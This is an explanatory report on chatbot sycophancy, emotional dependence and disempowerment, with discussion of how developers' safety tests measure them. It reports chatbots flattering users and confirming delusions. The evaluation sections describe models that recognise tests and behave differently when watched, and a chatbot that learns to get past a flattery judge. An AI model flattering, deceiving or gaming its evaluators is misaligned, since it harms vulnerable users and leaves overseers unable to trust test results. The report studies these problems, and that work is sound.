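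Marmot also warns against dismissing a cause because it explains little of the variation between people. In a study of British civil servants, age, smoking and employment level together explained 7 percent of the individual variation in lung cancer deaths, yet 95 percent of those deaths were among smokers. So heavier ChatGPT use could still matter even though it accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation in how sociable people became. But smoking multiplies the risk of lung cancer many times, and it explains little of the variation because most smokers never get the disease. None of the trials of chatbot style found an increase in risk close to that size. In the trial of relationship-seeking by Kirk and colleagues, the friendly chatbots raised the share of people with signs of dependency by a factor of about 1.2.

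Rose's argument often holds, but it has exceptions. *Prevention, precision prevention and precision medicine* cites phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder. Doctors screen newborns for it so they can change the diets of the few who have it. Changing every baby's diet would be absurd. If chatbots harm almost only people already prone to psychosis, protecting those people would make more sense than changing the chatbots' style for everyone.

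Rose was also comparing different people's risk of the same condition. Weighing cooler friendships against suicides requires judging how many cooler friendships are as bad as one suicide, and counting cases cannot settle that.

### From a trial to a million users

Kirk and colleagues' number needed to harm, described earlier, converts directly into cases:

extra cases per million people exposed = 1,000,000 / number needed to harm

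A number needed to harm of 23 means that about 43,000 more people per million would show the pattern with a friendly chatbot than with a cold one. For a friendly chatbot and personal topics combined, the number needed to harm is 11, which means about 91,000 extra cases per million.

A "case" here is a person whose questionnaire answers show them liking the chatbot less but missing it more, not a person with an illness. By the same estimates, about 210,000 people in a million would show this pattern even with the cold chatbot. Since no company sells a chatbot that cold, the figures don't show how many cases a company would prevent by toning down an existing product.

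The estimates are also imprecise. The 95 percent intervals, calculated from the published p-values, are roughly zero to 87,000 extra cases for the first figure and 29,000 to 153,000 for the second.

A small change in an average can be turned into cases in a similar way. Suppose that people's satisfaction with their social lives follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, and that the lowest 5 percent count as having a problem. The cut-off is then 1.645 standard deviations below the average. If everyone's satisfaction falls by 0.2 standard deviations, the old cut-off is only 1.445 below the new average, and the share of people below it is

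Φ(−1.445) ≈ 0.074

where Φ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given point. The share with a problem has risen from 5 percent to about 7.4 percent, or by 24,000 people per million. The proportional increase is larger at the extremes. The same shift takes the share below a 1 percent cut-off to 1.7 percent, and it nearly doubles the share below a cut-off of one in a thousand.

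A shift of 0.2 is about the size of the drop in social satisfaction that Ibrahim and colleagues found after three weeks with a sycophantic chatbot instead of a neutral one. But the calculation assumes that the bell curve holds at the extremes and that everyone moves by the same amount. There could be more than 24,000 extra cases if the least satisfied people were affected more than others, or none if they were unaffected and nobody else fell far enough to join them. The cut-off is also arbitrary, and a person can cross it with very little change in satisfaction.

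The same method shows that a null result may not rule out harm to many people. For emotional health, Kirk and colleagues' confidence interval reached 0.05 standard deviations in either direction. If 5 percent of people normally fall below a cut-off, a drop of that size would raise the share to about 5.5 percent, and an equal rise would lower it to about 4.5 percent. So the trial is compatible with friendly chatbots harming about 5,000 people in a million, or helping as many.

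### Rates in real conversations

Companies can look for harm in real conversations, where severe cases are easier to recognise than slight shifts in an average. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They call people disempowered to the extent that they hold inaccurate beliefs, make value judgements that are not authentically their own, or act against their values. Researchers can seldom tell from a transcript what someone truly values, so the ratings measure only disempowerment potential. The rates below come from Anthropic's summary of the study, and some are approximate.

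| Kind of potential | What it means | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The conversation could leave the user with false beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | The user hands moral judgements to the chatbot | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user hands over decisions or actions that involve personal values | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

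Each severe form occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Mild reality distortion, in which the chatbot is sycophantic or lets a minor error pass, was about 22 times as common as the severe form, in which it confirms a delusion or makes up information. The severe conversations do more harm in total if each does more than about 22 times as much damage as a mild one. That seems likely if the chatbot confirms someone's belief that a government is plotting against them in the severe case and fails to correct a statistic in the mild one.

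Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as users acting on a false belief or regretting a message Claude had drafted. They found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048 percent of conversations and of actual action distortion in 0.018 percent. They consider these figures probably a lower bound, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never return to tell it.

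The risk is much higher in personal conversations. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential of some kind, according to the paper (about 9.5 percent in a chart in Anthropic's summary). The rate was around 5 or 6 percent for health and for society and culture. It was below 1 percent for software development, which made up about 40 percent of conversations and so lowered the overall average.

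Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately, so they can't tell how many people were involved in those with severe reality distortion. If such conversations occurred at random, someone who had 500 conversations a year would have about a 32 percent chance of at least one. But they probably recur among the same people, so most users would have none and a few would have many.

In the rated conversations described earlier, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before, but the rise continued gradually over several months, so the new models can't fully explain it.

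A shift toward personal topics can't fully explain the increase either, because the rates also rose within those topics. People may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Or, as Claude made fewer basic mistakes, people may have complained about them less, so that personal conversations made up a larger share of the ones they rated. Anthropic also says that sycophancy has declined across generations of its models. If so, Claude's agreeableness alone probably doesn't explain the increase.

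OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the share of users who show certain signs in a given week. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converts two of these shares into numbers of people, based on the roughly 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time. In September 2026, OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users.

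| Sign | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users | People, at 1.2 billion users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

The last column assumes that the shares have stayed the same since October 2025, although both the model and its users have changed. Adding the rows would count some people more than once, because some show more than one sign. Multiplying a weekly figure by 52 doesn't give a yearly one, because many of the same people will reappear from week to week.

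False positives matter a lot at such low rates, as OpenAI acknowledges. Suppose that 5 in 10,000 users actually show signs of psychosis, and that a detector catches 90 percent of them but wrongly flags 2 in 10,000 of the other users. The measured rate would be 0.065 percent, and nearly a third of the flagged users would have been flagged wrongly.

The figures for psychosis and suicidal planning show how many people in crisis may be talking to ChatGPT, whatever caused the crisis. They do not show how many people ChatGPT has harmed, and a kind reply could help some people in crisis.

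### The case for putting rare failures first

Some rare harms, such as a suicide or an attack, can't be undone. By contrast, a company can withdraw a flattering model within days, as OpenAI did in April 2025, and most of its users may recover from any small harm.

Rare failures can also be catastrophic. If a chatbot gave real help to someone building a biological weapon, the victims would include people who had never used a chatbot. Suppose the chance of such an attack is 1 in 10,000 a year, and that it would kill a million people who would each have lived another 50 years. The average loss would be 5,000 years of life per year. If the chance were 1 in 100, the average loss would be 500,000.

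For a billion users, the total in the invented attachment example at the start of this section ranges from about 33,000 years if the attachment lasts a month to 800,000 if it lasts two years. Either the common harm or the rare one could therefore be larger, depending on probabilities and durations that nobody knows well. Averages also leave out some of the reasons to prevent catastrophes. An attack that killed a million people could do lasting damage to the surviving society, and many people would accept a higher average loss to avoid even a small chance of such an attack.

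Refusing to give instructions for making a nerve agent takes little away from ordinary users, since hardly anyone has a good reason to want them, but making a chatbot less warm might hurt people who benefit from the warmth. Dangerous instructions are also much easier to test for than a slight change in people's friendships, which may take a trial with thousands of participants to detect.

Severe cases aren't always clear-cut. When OpenAI asked clinicians to judge replies to users who showed signs of psychosis, suicidal thoughts or emotional reliance, the clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time. Extra protection for people in crisis can still be efficient. *Prevention, precision prevention and precision medicine* explains that the more common an outcome is in a group, the fewer people there need treatment to prevent one case.

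### The case for giving ordinary style more weight

Measures aimed at a whole population often fail because millions of people have to change their habits for little personal gain. Changing a chatbot's default style avoids this problem because a developer can do it for everyone in a single update. The company's incentives are a more likely obstacle, since users rated conversations with disempowerment potential above average.

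A change in ordinary style might also prevent some severe cases. Sharma and colleagues found that sycophantic validation was the most common mechanism behind moderate and severe reality distortion, and that outright fabrication was rare. Most of these conversations escalated, with users seeking confirmation and then building on it. In the severe cases, Claude told some users that they were prophets and others that intelligence agencies were following them, with replies such as "CONFIRMED". If less validation earlier in a conversation stopped some of this escalation, a modest change for everyone would also protect the people at highest risk.

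The strongest reason not to treat ordinary style and rare failures as competing priorities is that one can escalate into the other, but this applies only to some failures. When users handed over moral judgements or decisions, most conversations stayed at about the same level instead of escalating. A less flattering chatbot would also do little to stop someone who wants to build a weapon, so developers still need separate safeguards for that.

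Developers can usually work on both problems, but they have to decide where the next researcher or the next month of testing would do the most good. That depends on how large each problem is and how much work has already gone into it. If hundreds of people were testing for weapons risks and only a few were measuring long-term effects on relationships, one more person could do more good in the smaller group even if weapons were the greater danger. In its own field, *The Paradox of Suicide Prevention* recommends combining measures for the whole population with protection for the people most at risk.

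### If the effects fade

All these totals depend on duration, and some effects do fade, as much of the friendly chatbots' appeal did in Kirk and colleagues' trial.

Other effects lasted or grew. People with friendly chatbots saw them as more like a friend and less like a tool, by about 14 points on a 100-point scale. This difference appeared by the end of the first week and then held steady. People who discussed personal matters relied on the chatbot more than people who discussed politics, and that gap grew from about 7 points to 10 over the month. They also felt more comfortable sharing personal thoughts, and that gap grew from about 4 points to 9.

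An effect that fades after each conversation can still be common if people keep coming back. When new cases appear at a steady rate, the number of people affected at any one time is

people affected = new cases per month × average duration in months

If, to invent some numbers, 10,000 people a month developed a problem that lasted three months, 30,000 would have it at any given time.

### If benefits make up for them

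A chatbot could do some harm and still leave people better off overall. Some Replika users credited the app with stopping their suicidal thoughts, and 93 percent of participants in Kirk and colleagues' study said they had enjoyed it. Any fair total has to include such benefits, weighted by size and duration just as the harms are.

The number needed to harm is already a net figure in one respect, since people the style protects offset people it harms. A difference of 4 people in 100 may mean that the friendly style caused the pattern in 4 people, or that it caused it in 10 and prevented it in 6. A trial that gives each person only one chatbot can't distinguish these possibilities, though in the second case 10 people are harmed and protecting the other 6 does little for them.

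Some of a chatbot's benefits may not depend on its agreeableness. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants benefited from an ordinary chatbot's advice, and most of that benefit disappeared when the researchers made the chatbot more sycophantic. If this result holds more widely, a company could make its chatbot less agreeable and keep most of its benefits. For loneliness, warmth and benefit may be harder to separate, because feeling heard seems to explain much of the relief.

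### If users choose it

Users often ask for the behavior that critics worry about. According to Anthropic, the people in these conversations asked questions such as "am I wrong?" and "what should I do?", usually accepted the answers with little resistance, and were not being passively manipulated. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that high ratings for such conversations might reflect "a robust human desire to defer". Denying adults the adviser they want would be paternalistic.

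The definition of disempowerment partly allows for this objection. Relying on someone else's judgement doesn't count as disempowering in itself, because patients rely on doctors and adults sometimes choose to give others authority over them. Losing a skill doesn't count either, unless people need it to see the world accurately or to live by their own values. For example, someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS isn't disempowered. People are disempowered if they end up with false beliefs or act against their own values. Some users regretted sending partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me".

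Choice is a weaker defence when people don't know what they are choosing. Most users who had come to believe a false story kept believing it, and few people in the quarrel experiments noticed that the approving chatbot was slanted. A user who takes flattery for an impartial opinion hasn't chosen to be flattered, unlike one who recognises the flattery and enjoys it anyway.

Users also cannot consent on behalf of other people. Some users ended relationships based on Claude's judgments of their partners. Like the sister in the birthday example, those partners had no say in which chatbot was judging them or how agreeable it was.

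## What safety evaluations measure and what they miss

Developers usually publish a system card with each new model, reporting how it did in safety tests. These cards are the best public evidence for the testing claim because they show which problems a company looked for and which results it chose to publish.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) begins with the seven most important things to know about the launch, which cover hacking ability, jailbreaks, misaligned behaviour, monitoring, mistakes in browsing and office work, and high-risk conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) has a list of six, nearly all about cyberattacks, biological weapons or the safeguards against them. Neither list mentions how agreeable the model is in ordinary conversation. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which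 are tricks that work on many forbidden requests.

That emphasis may be right, given how much damage a single attack could do. But a reader who wants to know about a model's everyday manner has to look further down.

### What the cards report

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September, covers similar topics to OpenAI's. Anthropic's June card for the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 includes results on style in its summary. The table groups some of the tests in these cards by what they check for. Mental health tests fall between the categories because they check for unacceptable replies in conversations that may begin normally.

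| Model | Test | What it looks for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Banned content on hard prompts | Rare failures | As good as GPT-5.6 Sol or better |
| GPT-6 Astra | Jailbreaks for severe biological risks | Rare failures | Resisted 98.2% of attacks (GPT-5.6 Sol: 10.3%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | Long simulated conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm | In between | Better than GPT-5.6 Sol |
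| GPT-6 Astra | Needless refusals and judgemental caveats | Ordinary style | Fewer than GPT-5.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Harmful requests, single reply | Rare failures | Slightly worse than Opus 5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Mental health | In between | About the same as Opus 5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Even-handedness on politics | Ordinary style | Slightly better than Opus 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Sycophancy | Ordinary style | Much better than Sonnet 4.6 |
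| Claude Sonnet 5 | "Wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralizing | Ordinary style | Slightly more common than with Sonnet 4.6 |

OpenAI and Anthropic both test style, but OpenAI's test of refusals and caveats only catches a model that is too cautious or preachy. A developer that relied on it alone could make a chatbot more agreeable and see the score improve. Anthropic's two measures for Sonnet 5 work better as a pair, because a model can't do well on both by being harsh to everyone or by praising everyone.

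In August 2026, OpenAI gave ChatGPT's free users a new default model for everyday chats. The card for that update, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), has sections on banned content, teenagers, images, mental health, jailbreaks, health questions, factual errors and dangerous capabilities, but none on sycophancy. OpenAI may have tested for sycophancy without publishing the result, since after the GPT-4o episode it promised to make such tests part of its launch process.

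OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, from August 2025, reports that sycophancy in real use fell by 69 percent for free users and 75 percent for paying users compared with GPT-4o. This measures the chatbot's default style in ordinary conversations, but it doesn't show whether people who received fewer sycophantic replies were any better off.

### OpenAI's tests for emotional reliance and mental health

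OpenAI added two tests to its standard set in October 2025, described in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The emotional reliance test looks for replies that break the company's rules on unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT or attachment to it. The mental health test looks for rule-breaking replies to users who may be experiencing delusions, psychosis or mania. Another model grades the replies, and the score is called not_unsafe:

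not_unsafe = replies that break no rule / all replies tested

Safety evaluations score each reply by whether it breaks a rule. A chatbot that flatters everybody a little can therefore get the same perfect score of 1 as one that flatters nobody, as long as neither encourages dependence openly enough to count as a violation.

OpenAI built both tests around conversations in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal replies, and it warns that the error rates don't represent average use. A score of 0.9 therefore doesn't mean that one in ten ordinary replies is unsafe.

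The emotional reliance score of ChatGPT's default model rose from 0.507 in the August 2025 version to 0.976 in the version OpenAI released on 3 October, and its mental health score rose from 0.273 to 0.926. No other category of banned content improved by more than 0.125. OpenAI worked on the update with more than 170 mental health experts, so a large improvement is plausible, but the choice of test cases probably exaggerates it.

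Suppose an old model and a new one each give a bad reply in 100 of the same 10,000 conversations, but never in the same conversation. If a company tests both models on only the 100 conversations where the old model failed, the old model passes none and the new one passes all of them, although they fail equally often across the full set. OpenAI acknowledges this effect in its jailbreak tests, where it expected earlier models to do poorly because it had designed the attacks to beat them.

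OpenAI's other figures suggest a real improvement, but a smaller one than on the mental health test, where the failure rate fell from 72.7 to 7.4 percent, a drop of about 90 percent. OpenAI estimated that in recent real conversations about mental health, 65 percent fewer replies fell short of what it wanted. Experts who compared the new model with GPT-4o on difficult conversations found 39 percent fewer undesirable replies, but this figure has a different baseline, so it can't be compared directly with the other two.

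### Longer conversations with simulated users

By August 2026, OpenAI was reporting a harder version of these tests. In the earlier version, the model wrote the final reply in a fixed conversation. In the newer one, a simulated user responds to whatever the model writes, and the grader checks each of the model's replies. OpenAI describes the simulated users as realistic but adversarial.

| Share of replies that broke no rule | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant (June update) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) |
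|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 98.7% | 96.5% | 98.9% | 96.1% |
| Mental health | 98.4% | 99.6% | 99.1% | 98.1% |
| Self-harm | 81.6% | 83.9% | 96.7% | 90.1% |

These scores can't be compared with those from October 2025, because the conversations and the method of counting have changed. The table shows no steady progress on emotional reliance. The August model broke the rules in 3.9 percent of its replies, up from 1.1 percent in June, although OpenAI found only the decline on self-harm statistically significant. According to the September card, GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in all three areas, while the cheaper GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna did about as well as the models they replaced.

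A score per reply can make a long conversation look safer than it is. If a conversation has *n* replies and each has the same independent chance *q* of breaking no rule, then

chance of at least one violation = 1 − *qⁿ*

If violations occurred independently, about 20 percent of 20-reply conversations would contain at least one at a score of 98.9 percent, and about 55 percent would at a score of 96.1 percent. Violations probably cluster in the same conversations, so the real shares would be lower. Still, a difference of under 3 points per reply could matter a good deal to someone who talks to the chatbot every evening.

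OpenAI also compared the new model with the old one in online experiments with real users. It saw no increase in undesirable replies, even for self-harm, where the new model had done clearly worse in the test with simulated users. The company plans to investigate the mismatch. Either the simulated test overestimates the problem or the online measurements miss some of it.

### Testing on ordinary conversations

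For the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI also used a method that comes closer to measuring average behaviour. It took a random sample of real text conversations between GPT-5.5 and users who let the company use their data. It then replaced the last reply in each with one from GPT-5.6 Sol and had an automated system label the new replies for banned content.

The simulation predicted that the share of replies breaking the mental health rules would fall from 0.03 to 0.02 percent. When OpenAI tested the method by having GPT-5.5 rewrite its own last replies, the estimated rates were typically within a factor of about 1.2 of the real ones. The August version of Sol broke the mental health rules in 1.9 percent of its replies to simulated users, nearly a hundred times the predicted rate of 0.02 percent. Most of that gap exists because few ordinary conversations involve a mental health problem.

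A test of default style could use the same sample but would need different labels. OpenAI could run the conversations through a grader that looks for one-sided judgments of people who aren't in the conversation, or for praise the work doesn't deserve, to estimate how often ordinary users receive such replies.

Even then, the method replaces only the last reply. GPT-5.5 wrote all the earlier ones, and Mehta and colleagues found that a chatbot's own earlier messages strongly predict its later ones. A blunt new model might sound flattering because it is continuing a flattering conversation. The simulation also can't show how the conversation would have gone if the new model had written every reply.

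### Anthropic's tests for sycophancy

Anthropic measures sycophancy mainly through an automated behavioral audit. One model sets up situations and plays the user, the model under test responds, and a judge model rates the transcript for traits such as sycophancy and encouragement of delusions. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 includes a separate sycophancy test on prompts provided by users, and comparisons with other companies' models using Petri, an open-source tool for such audits.

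In December 2025, Anthropic reported that its 4.5 models scored 70 to 85 percent lower than Opus 4.1 on sycophancy and encouragement of delusions. These figures show relative performance, not absolute rates, according to a chart caption in *Protecting the wellbeing of our users*, MarketNews' repost of the announcement. An 80 percent improvement could mean that sycophantic replies fell from 50 in 100 to 10, which would still be frequent, or from 5 in 100 to 1.

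Neither version would show how often bad behaviour occurs in ordinary use, because the audit is meant to draw it out. Disempowerment potential in rated conversations rose during 2025 while the sycophancy scores improved, so someone who saw only the scores would have had no reason to suspect anything was getting worse.

Another difficulty is that models increasingly recognise tests. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) examines the card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. For each audit transcript, an investigator model looks at readouts of the tested model's internal activity, and a judge rates the evidence from 1 to 10. A rating of 6 or more means the tested model treated the situation as a test and this affected something it did. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43 percent of transcripts, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5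 and 32 percent for Opus 5.

As cheema argues, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, a model's behaviour changes when it suspects it is being tested. If the model gives franker answers when it suspects a test, its sycophancy score will understate how sycophantic it is with the public. Anthropic could get some idea of the difference by comparing sycophancy scores for transcripts in which the model shows high and low awareness of being tested, though the situations that give a test away may also differ in other ways.

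### Scoring how a conversation develops

Anthropic's results on suicide and self-harm show how much a test of single replies can miss. Opus 4.1 responded appropriately to 97.2 percent of single messages and Opus 4.5 to 98.6 percent, so the models seemed almost equally safe. In longer conversations, the rates were 56 percent for Opus 4.1 and 86 percent for Opus 4.5. The longer conversations may also have been harder in other ways, but a company that ran only the single-message test would have seen little reason to prefer the newer model.

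*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a 2026 paper mentioned earlier for its account of users drifting into delusions, proposes judging a chatbot's safety by the trajectory of a conversation instead of its end point. The simplest way to do this is to rate every reply and calculate the slope. If *s* is the rating of a reply and *t* its position in the conversation, then

slope = Σ(*t* − average *t*)(*s* − average *s*) / Σ(*t* − average *t*)²

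Suppose a judge rates five replies for sycophancy on a scale from 1 to 10. One chatbot gets 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 and another gets 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. Both average 3, and both would pass a test that flags only ratings of 6 or more. But the first has a slope of 0 and the second a slope of 1, so the second would reach 6 on its next reply if the trend continued.

This would help with cases like that of the man whose colleagues went to lunch without him, where only the sequence of replies was alarming. To detect such a sequence, a test would have to continue the conversation from one day to the next, or at least give the chatbot its memory of the earlier chats.

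The slope can also mislead. A chatbot that starts out extremely sycophantic and stays that way has a slope of 0. A user who slowly reveals good reasons to be angry should get increasingly supportive replies, so a rising rating is only a bad sign if the replies are more supportive than the facts justify. Trajectory evaluation therefore requires judging each reply as well as measuring change.

Among newer tests, SIM-VAIL simulates conversations about mental health, while EUDAIMONIA uses data from real users. SIM-VAIL grades the chatbot on many dimensions, so the same reply can count as both warm and reinforcing a false belief.

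### Simulated users, recorded users and AI judges

A simulated user can respond to anything a chatbot writes, and a researcher can test ten models with the same simulated user. But a simulated user doesn't lose sleep, become attached to the chatbot or lose touch with family. Its personality also depends on the researcher's instructions. Adversarial simulated users that push toward a crisis are useful for finding failures, but Phang and colleagues found that most people rarely or never show emotional engagement with ChatGPT. Average results across crisis scenarios are therefore a poor guide to their experience.

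Real users' messages avoid that problem, but recorded users can't respond to a new reply. If the original chatbot agreed that the woman's sister was selfish, her next message will build on that, even when the model under test has just asked for the sister's side of the story. After a turn or two, the conversation stops making sense. Researchers can either replace only the last reply, as OpenAI did, or have a model continue in the user's voice, which means simulating the user again.

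Test results also depend on how researchers reach the chatbot. Many tests go through the programming interface meant for developers, while most people use an app with its own system prompt, memory and filters. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* compared the two and found that social sycophancy differed between them. OpenAI runs its tests of banned content without the extra safeguards in its products, to check the model's underlying behaviour. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, the model did worse than earlier ones in conversations about suicide and self-harm, and Anthropic dealt with much of the problem through the system prompt on its website. Outside researchers working without that prompt would therefore have tested a somewhat different chatbot from the one people were using.

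Nearly all these tests also rely on AI judges, because nobody could read so many transcripts. A judge's errors blur the differences between models as well as adding noise:

measured rate = (true rate × share of cases caught) + ((1 − true rate) × share of good replies wrongly flagged)

Suppose a judge catches 80 percent of sycophantic replies and wrongly flags 10 percent of the others. A model that is sycophantic in 10 percent of its replies would have a measured rate of 17 percent. If the developer halves the true rate to 5 percent, the measured rate falls only to 13.5 percent, so a 50 percent reduction appears to be about 21 percent.

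Errors that depend on style are worse because they can cause an evaluation to rank models incorrectly. Some of the tests described earlier seem to mistake courtesy for agreement. A judge that does this would rank a tactful, honest chatbot below a curt one that sides with the user just as often.

Human judges wouldn't settle every case either. The clinicians who judged OpenAI's replies often disagreed with one another, as did the annotators in the study by Cheng and colleagues. Some of this comes from carelessness or poor instructions, but much of it comes from different views about when support becomes too much. One clinician may think a frightened user needs comfort before any correction, while another may think the comfort will confirm the delusion. Test designers usually resolve this by writing a standard for the judge to apply, which makes the scores more consistent even if the standard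 is wrong.

In Sonnet 5's results, sycophancy fell a lot and discouraging "wet-blanket" replies rose a little. Most people would probably accept that trade, but rating transcripts can't show how much discouragement is worth accepting for a given reduction in flattery, because that depends on how each affects the people who read it.

### Linking scores to people's lives

A model can score better for style without leaving users better off, whereas a better score on a test for dangerous instructions does mean the model is safer.

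In the trials described earlier, a chatbot's sycophancy did not always predict its effects on users. Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot was sycophantic but moved people away from their initial leanings. Kirk and colleagues' friendly chatbots were far more sycophantic than the cold ones but had the same effect on emotional health. A sycophancy test would probably have ranked the friendliest version as the most worrying, but people became more attached to a milder one. Sycophancy scores are still relevant, since Ibrahim and colleagues found a small drop in social satisfaction among users of a sycophantic chatbot.

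Medical researchers have a similar problem with surrogate measures, such as using blood pressure to judge a drug meant to prevent strokes. A surrogate is useful only if trials have shown that changing it changes the outcome. For chatbots, researchers would randomly assign people to several versions with different test scores, follow them for weeks or months, and fit

difference in outcome = *a* + *b* × difference in score

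If the test is a good surrogate, *b* will be clearly different from zero and *a* will be close to zero. A large *a* would mean that the versions affect people in some way the test doesn't detect. The researchers should then use the equation to predict the result of a trial with a new model, and check the prediction against the actual result.

Researchers could measure loneliness, dependence, time spent with others, or whether people still hold a false belief a month later. How much people like the chatbot can't be the outcome, since they often like the versions that critics worry about. Researchers could also ask a friend or relative of each participant, who might notice a change that the participant doesn't. One group should have no chatbot, or use whatever its members would otherwise have used.

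Such a trial would have to be large. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of size *d* between two groups, researchers need roughly

people per group = 16 / *d*²

Detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, like the drop in social satisfaction, requires about 400 people per group. Detecting an effect of 0.05, which could still push thousands of people in every million below a cut-off, requires about 6,400 per group. If only 39 percent of participants finished, as in the ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues, researchers comparing two versions of a chatbot would need to recruit nearly 33,000 people to detect the smaller effect.

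Most universities could not run a study that large, but it would include fewer than one in 36,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users. OpenAI already runs online experiments that compare models and uses them to count undesirable replies. It would also need to ask people, with their consent, how they are doing some weeks later, and to keep track of those who quit. Some people leave because a chatbot upset them and others because they no longer need it, and either can distort the result.

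A harder problem is that models change faster than long trials can test them. OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model in May, June and August 2026, so a three-month trial that began with the May version would have ended two updates later. Developers can't run a long trial before releasing every update, but they could run one every year or two to check that their quick tests still predict what happens to people. They would need to repeat it because training a model to do well on a test can stop the score from predicting the outcome. For example, a chatbot might learn to avoid the phrases a judge counts as flattery but keep taking the user's side in politer words.

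## Ways to change the style, and what they cost

A developer who wants a less agreeable chatbot can start by changing the reward. Shapira and colleagues explain mathematically how training turns a slight preference for agreement into a strong one, and they derive the smallest change to the reward that prevents this.

### A penalty for agreeing

Let π* be the policy that ordinary training would produce for a prompt in which the user holds a false belief. Shapira and colleagues look for a policy π that agrees with the belief no more often than the base policy did, and otherwise stays as close as possible to π*:

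minimise KL(π ‖ π*), provided that agreement under π ≤ agreement under π_base

The solution is to subtract the same penalty λ from the reward of every agreeing reply. With A equal to 1 for agreement and 0 for correction, as before,

corrected reward = r(y) − λA(y)

To find λ, let *p* be the base policy's rate of agreement. Let m₁ be the average of exp(βr) over its agreeing replies, and m₀ the average over its correcting ones. Training multiplies the probability of each reply by exp(β × corrected reward), so

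agreement after training = *p*m₁exp(−βλ) / [*p*m₁exp(−βλ) + (1 − *p*)m₀]

This equals *p* when m₁exp(−βλ) = m₀. Taking logarithms gives

λ = (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀)

If m₁ is smaller than m₀, training already makes agreement rarer and the penalty is zero.

In the earlier example, agreeing replies had a reward of 1, correcting replies had 0.5, and β was 2. The penalty is ½ × ln(7.39/2.72) = 0.5. With this penalty, agreement stays at 40 percent instead of rising to 64 percent.

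Here the penalty equals the gap between the two rewards, but subtracting the average gap isn't always enough. Suppose half the agreeing replies have a reward of 1.5 and half have 0.5. Their average is still 1, but m₁ rises to about 11.4 because the exponential weights replies with higher rewards more heavily. The penalty must now be about 0.72.

The correction is the smallest possible because it changes only the split between replies that agree with the user and replies that correct them, and by no more than the condition requires. Within each group, the relative likelihoods stay the same. If ordinary training would have made one agreeing reply three times as likely as another, it stays three times as likely. Any other policy that met the condition would either move the split further or change the relative likelihoods within a group, and both would take it further from π*.

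The penalty stops agreement from rising but doesn't reduce existing agreement. If a chatbot learned to agree from its example replies, as some of the evidence suggests, it will go on agreeing at that rate. The formula also gives a different λ for each prompt, which would take a lot of computation and might not carry over to new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore derive a version with a single penalty for all prompts that contain a false belief. It keeps the average rate of agreement steady, though the rate could still rise on some prompts and fall on others.

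Both versions need a program that detects agreement and a way to establish that the user is wrong. Mistakes about whether the user is wrong are harmful. Suppose the user is right, the base policy agrees 90 percent of the time, and the rewards and β are as in the first example. Ordinary training would raise agreement to 96 percent. Applying the 0.5 penalty by mistake would keep it at 90 percent, so the chatbot would contradict a correct user in 10 conversations out of 100 instead of 4.

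In the quarrel with the sister, nobody can label the woman's belief false. Agreement can be implicit, as when a reply mentions only the facts that favour her. A chatbot trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues have not tested their minimal penalty in training, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal from the reward reduced sycophancy when a program picked the best of several replies.

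### Asking for ratings later

Another approach is to keep the reward formula but collect people's ratings later. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, friendly chatbots lost more than half of their advantage over cold ones within a month, so training on later ratings would reward friendliness less.

The wording of the question matters, though. Over the same month people became sadder about losing the chatbot, so asking whether they would miss it could reward attachment. Asking whether they were glad they sent a message the chatbot drafted might work better, since users often regretted such messages. That question would not help with false beliefs, because people don't regret a belief they still hold.

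Delayed ratings are also much less informative. If someone has 60 conversations in a month and gives one rating at the end, the developer can't tell which conversations affected it. People who quit during the month give no rating. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight, but no developer appears to have published a comparison of chatbots trained on immediate ratings with those trained on delayed ones.

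### What the written rules say

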